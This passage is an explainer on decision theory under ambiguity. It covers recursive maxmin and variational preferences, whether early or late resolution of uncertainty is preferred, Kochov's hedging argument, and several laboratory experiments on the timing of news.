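An agent whose rule I is concave but not maxmin sometimes strictly prefers early news and never prefers late news. Suppose I takes the expected square root of a payoff and squares the result, the bet f pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, the sure payment x is 1, and β is 0.9. With early news she faces 10 or 1, which is worth about 4.33 to her. With late news the value is 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25. Early news is worth more because she evaluates the sure payment and the bet together, which makes her less cautious about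 the bet.

Strzalecki finds a similar division for repeated bets. Recursive maxmin agents are indifferent between one draw that fixes their payment forever and a new draw from a new urn at each date. Agents in the other commonly used models prefer new draws, so it is hard to tell from their choices whether they dislike unknown odds or prefer a particular timing.

*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) shows that recursive preferences that are monotone and averse to uncertainty must be variational. An agent with variational preferences takes the expectation under each probability distribution, adds a penalty that is larger the more implausible she finds that distribution, and uses the lowest total. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero for the distributions in her set and infinite for all others.

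Despite what these results might suggest, an uncertainty-averse agent can have a reason to want news later. In *Ambiguity and the Value of Late Resolution of Uncertainty*, a working paper from July 2026, Kochov shows that this can happen if the agent evaluates recursively, because early news about one source of uncertainty can stop that source from hedging another.

The urn with two draws shows how this can happen. Suppose both bets pay at date 2. If the agent sees both balls at that date, she values the pair, red followed by black, at 1. If she sees the first ball at date 1 and re-evaluates, she values the pair at 0.8. She would therefore give up to 0.2 to avoid seeing the first ball early, even though she has no decision to make between the draws.

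This does not contradict Strzalecki's theorem, because in his comparison everything except a single bet is certain. Changing when the news about that bet arrives cannot break a hedge, because the bet has nothing to hedge. Kochov's agent holds a position that depends on two sources of uncertainty, and the timing of the news determines whether she evaluates them jointly.

Kochov illustrates the effect with a dynamic urn problem and shows that a special case of it is equivalent to a choice, without dates, between composite bets on two urns. An experimenter could use such bets to test the mechanism directly without making subjects wait, so a preference for early or late news could not affect the result.

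### Experiments on timing with unknown odds

Recursive maxmin agents do not mind whether all the news comes early or late, but they can dislike getting it in pieces. In the three-colour urn, a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 if the agent learns the colour all at once, but 4/9 if she first learns whether the ball is yellow.

In *Preferences over timing of uncertainty under risk and ambiguity*, Zarate-Pina (2021) compared both kinds of timing in an online experiment with students. Each student made 20 choices between lotteries whose result depended on a numbered ball. Some students faced an urn with balls numbered from 1 to 100, while others faced an urn with another hundred balls whose numbers not even the experimenter knew. In the gradual lotteries, a first draw revealed whether the final number would be above or below a threshold.

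With known odds, most students strictly preferred to get the news all at once, whether the chance of winning was 10%, 50% or 90%. With unknown odds, most also disliked gradual news when their chance of winning was medium or high, but most liked it when the chance was low. None of the models that Zarate-Pina considered, including maxmin and Choquet expected utility, can explain this switch.

Students expressed strict preferences between early and late news less often than between gradual and one-shot news. This fits Strzalecki's maxmin agents, but students who knew the odds showed the same pattern, so it doesn't particularly support maxmin. The experiment also provides little evidence about Kochov's effect, since each lottery was a single bet with nothing to hedge.

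Delay may also change how people feel about unknown odds. The summary *liu and onculer 2017 on ambiguity* (2017) describes an experiment by Yuanyuan Liu and Ayse Öncüler in which delaying the resolution of uncertainty by a year weakened people's aversion to ambiguity when a gain was likely. If so, the rule I differs between near and distant news, contrary to Strzalecki's assumption, and people may value a hedge against a distant uncertainty less than an equally good hedge against a near one.

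Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018), in *Discriminating between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, designed a test for a related question, whether people want to hedge between ambiguities that resolve independently. Models of ambiguity aversion disagree about this. An experimenter could study the effect of early news on a hedge by offering bets on red and then black from one urn. Subjects would price the pair twice, once with the first ball shown early and once with both balls shown together. Repeating the questions with an urn of known composition would measure any general taste for early or late news. A recursive maxmin agent would pay more for the pair when both balls appear together, but only if she did not know the urn's composition.
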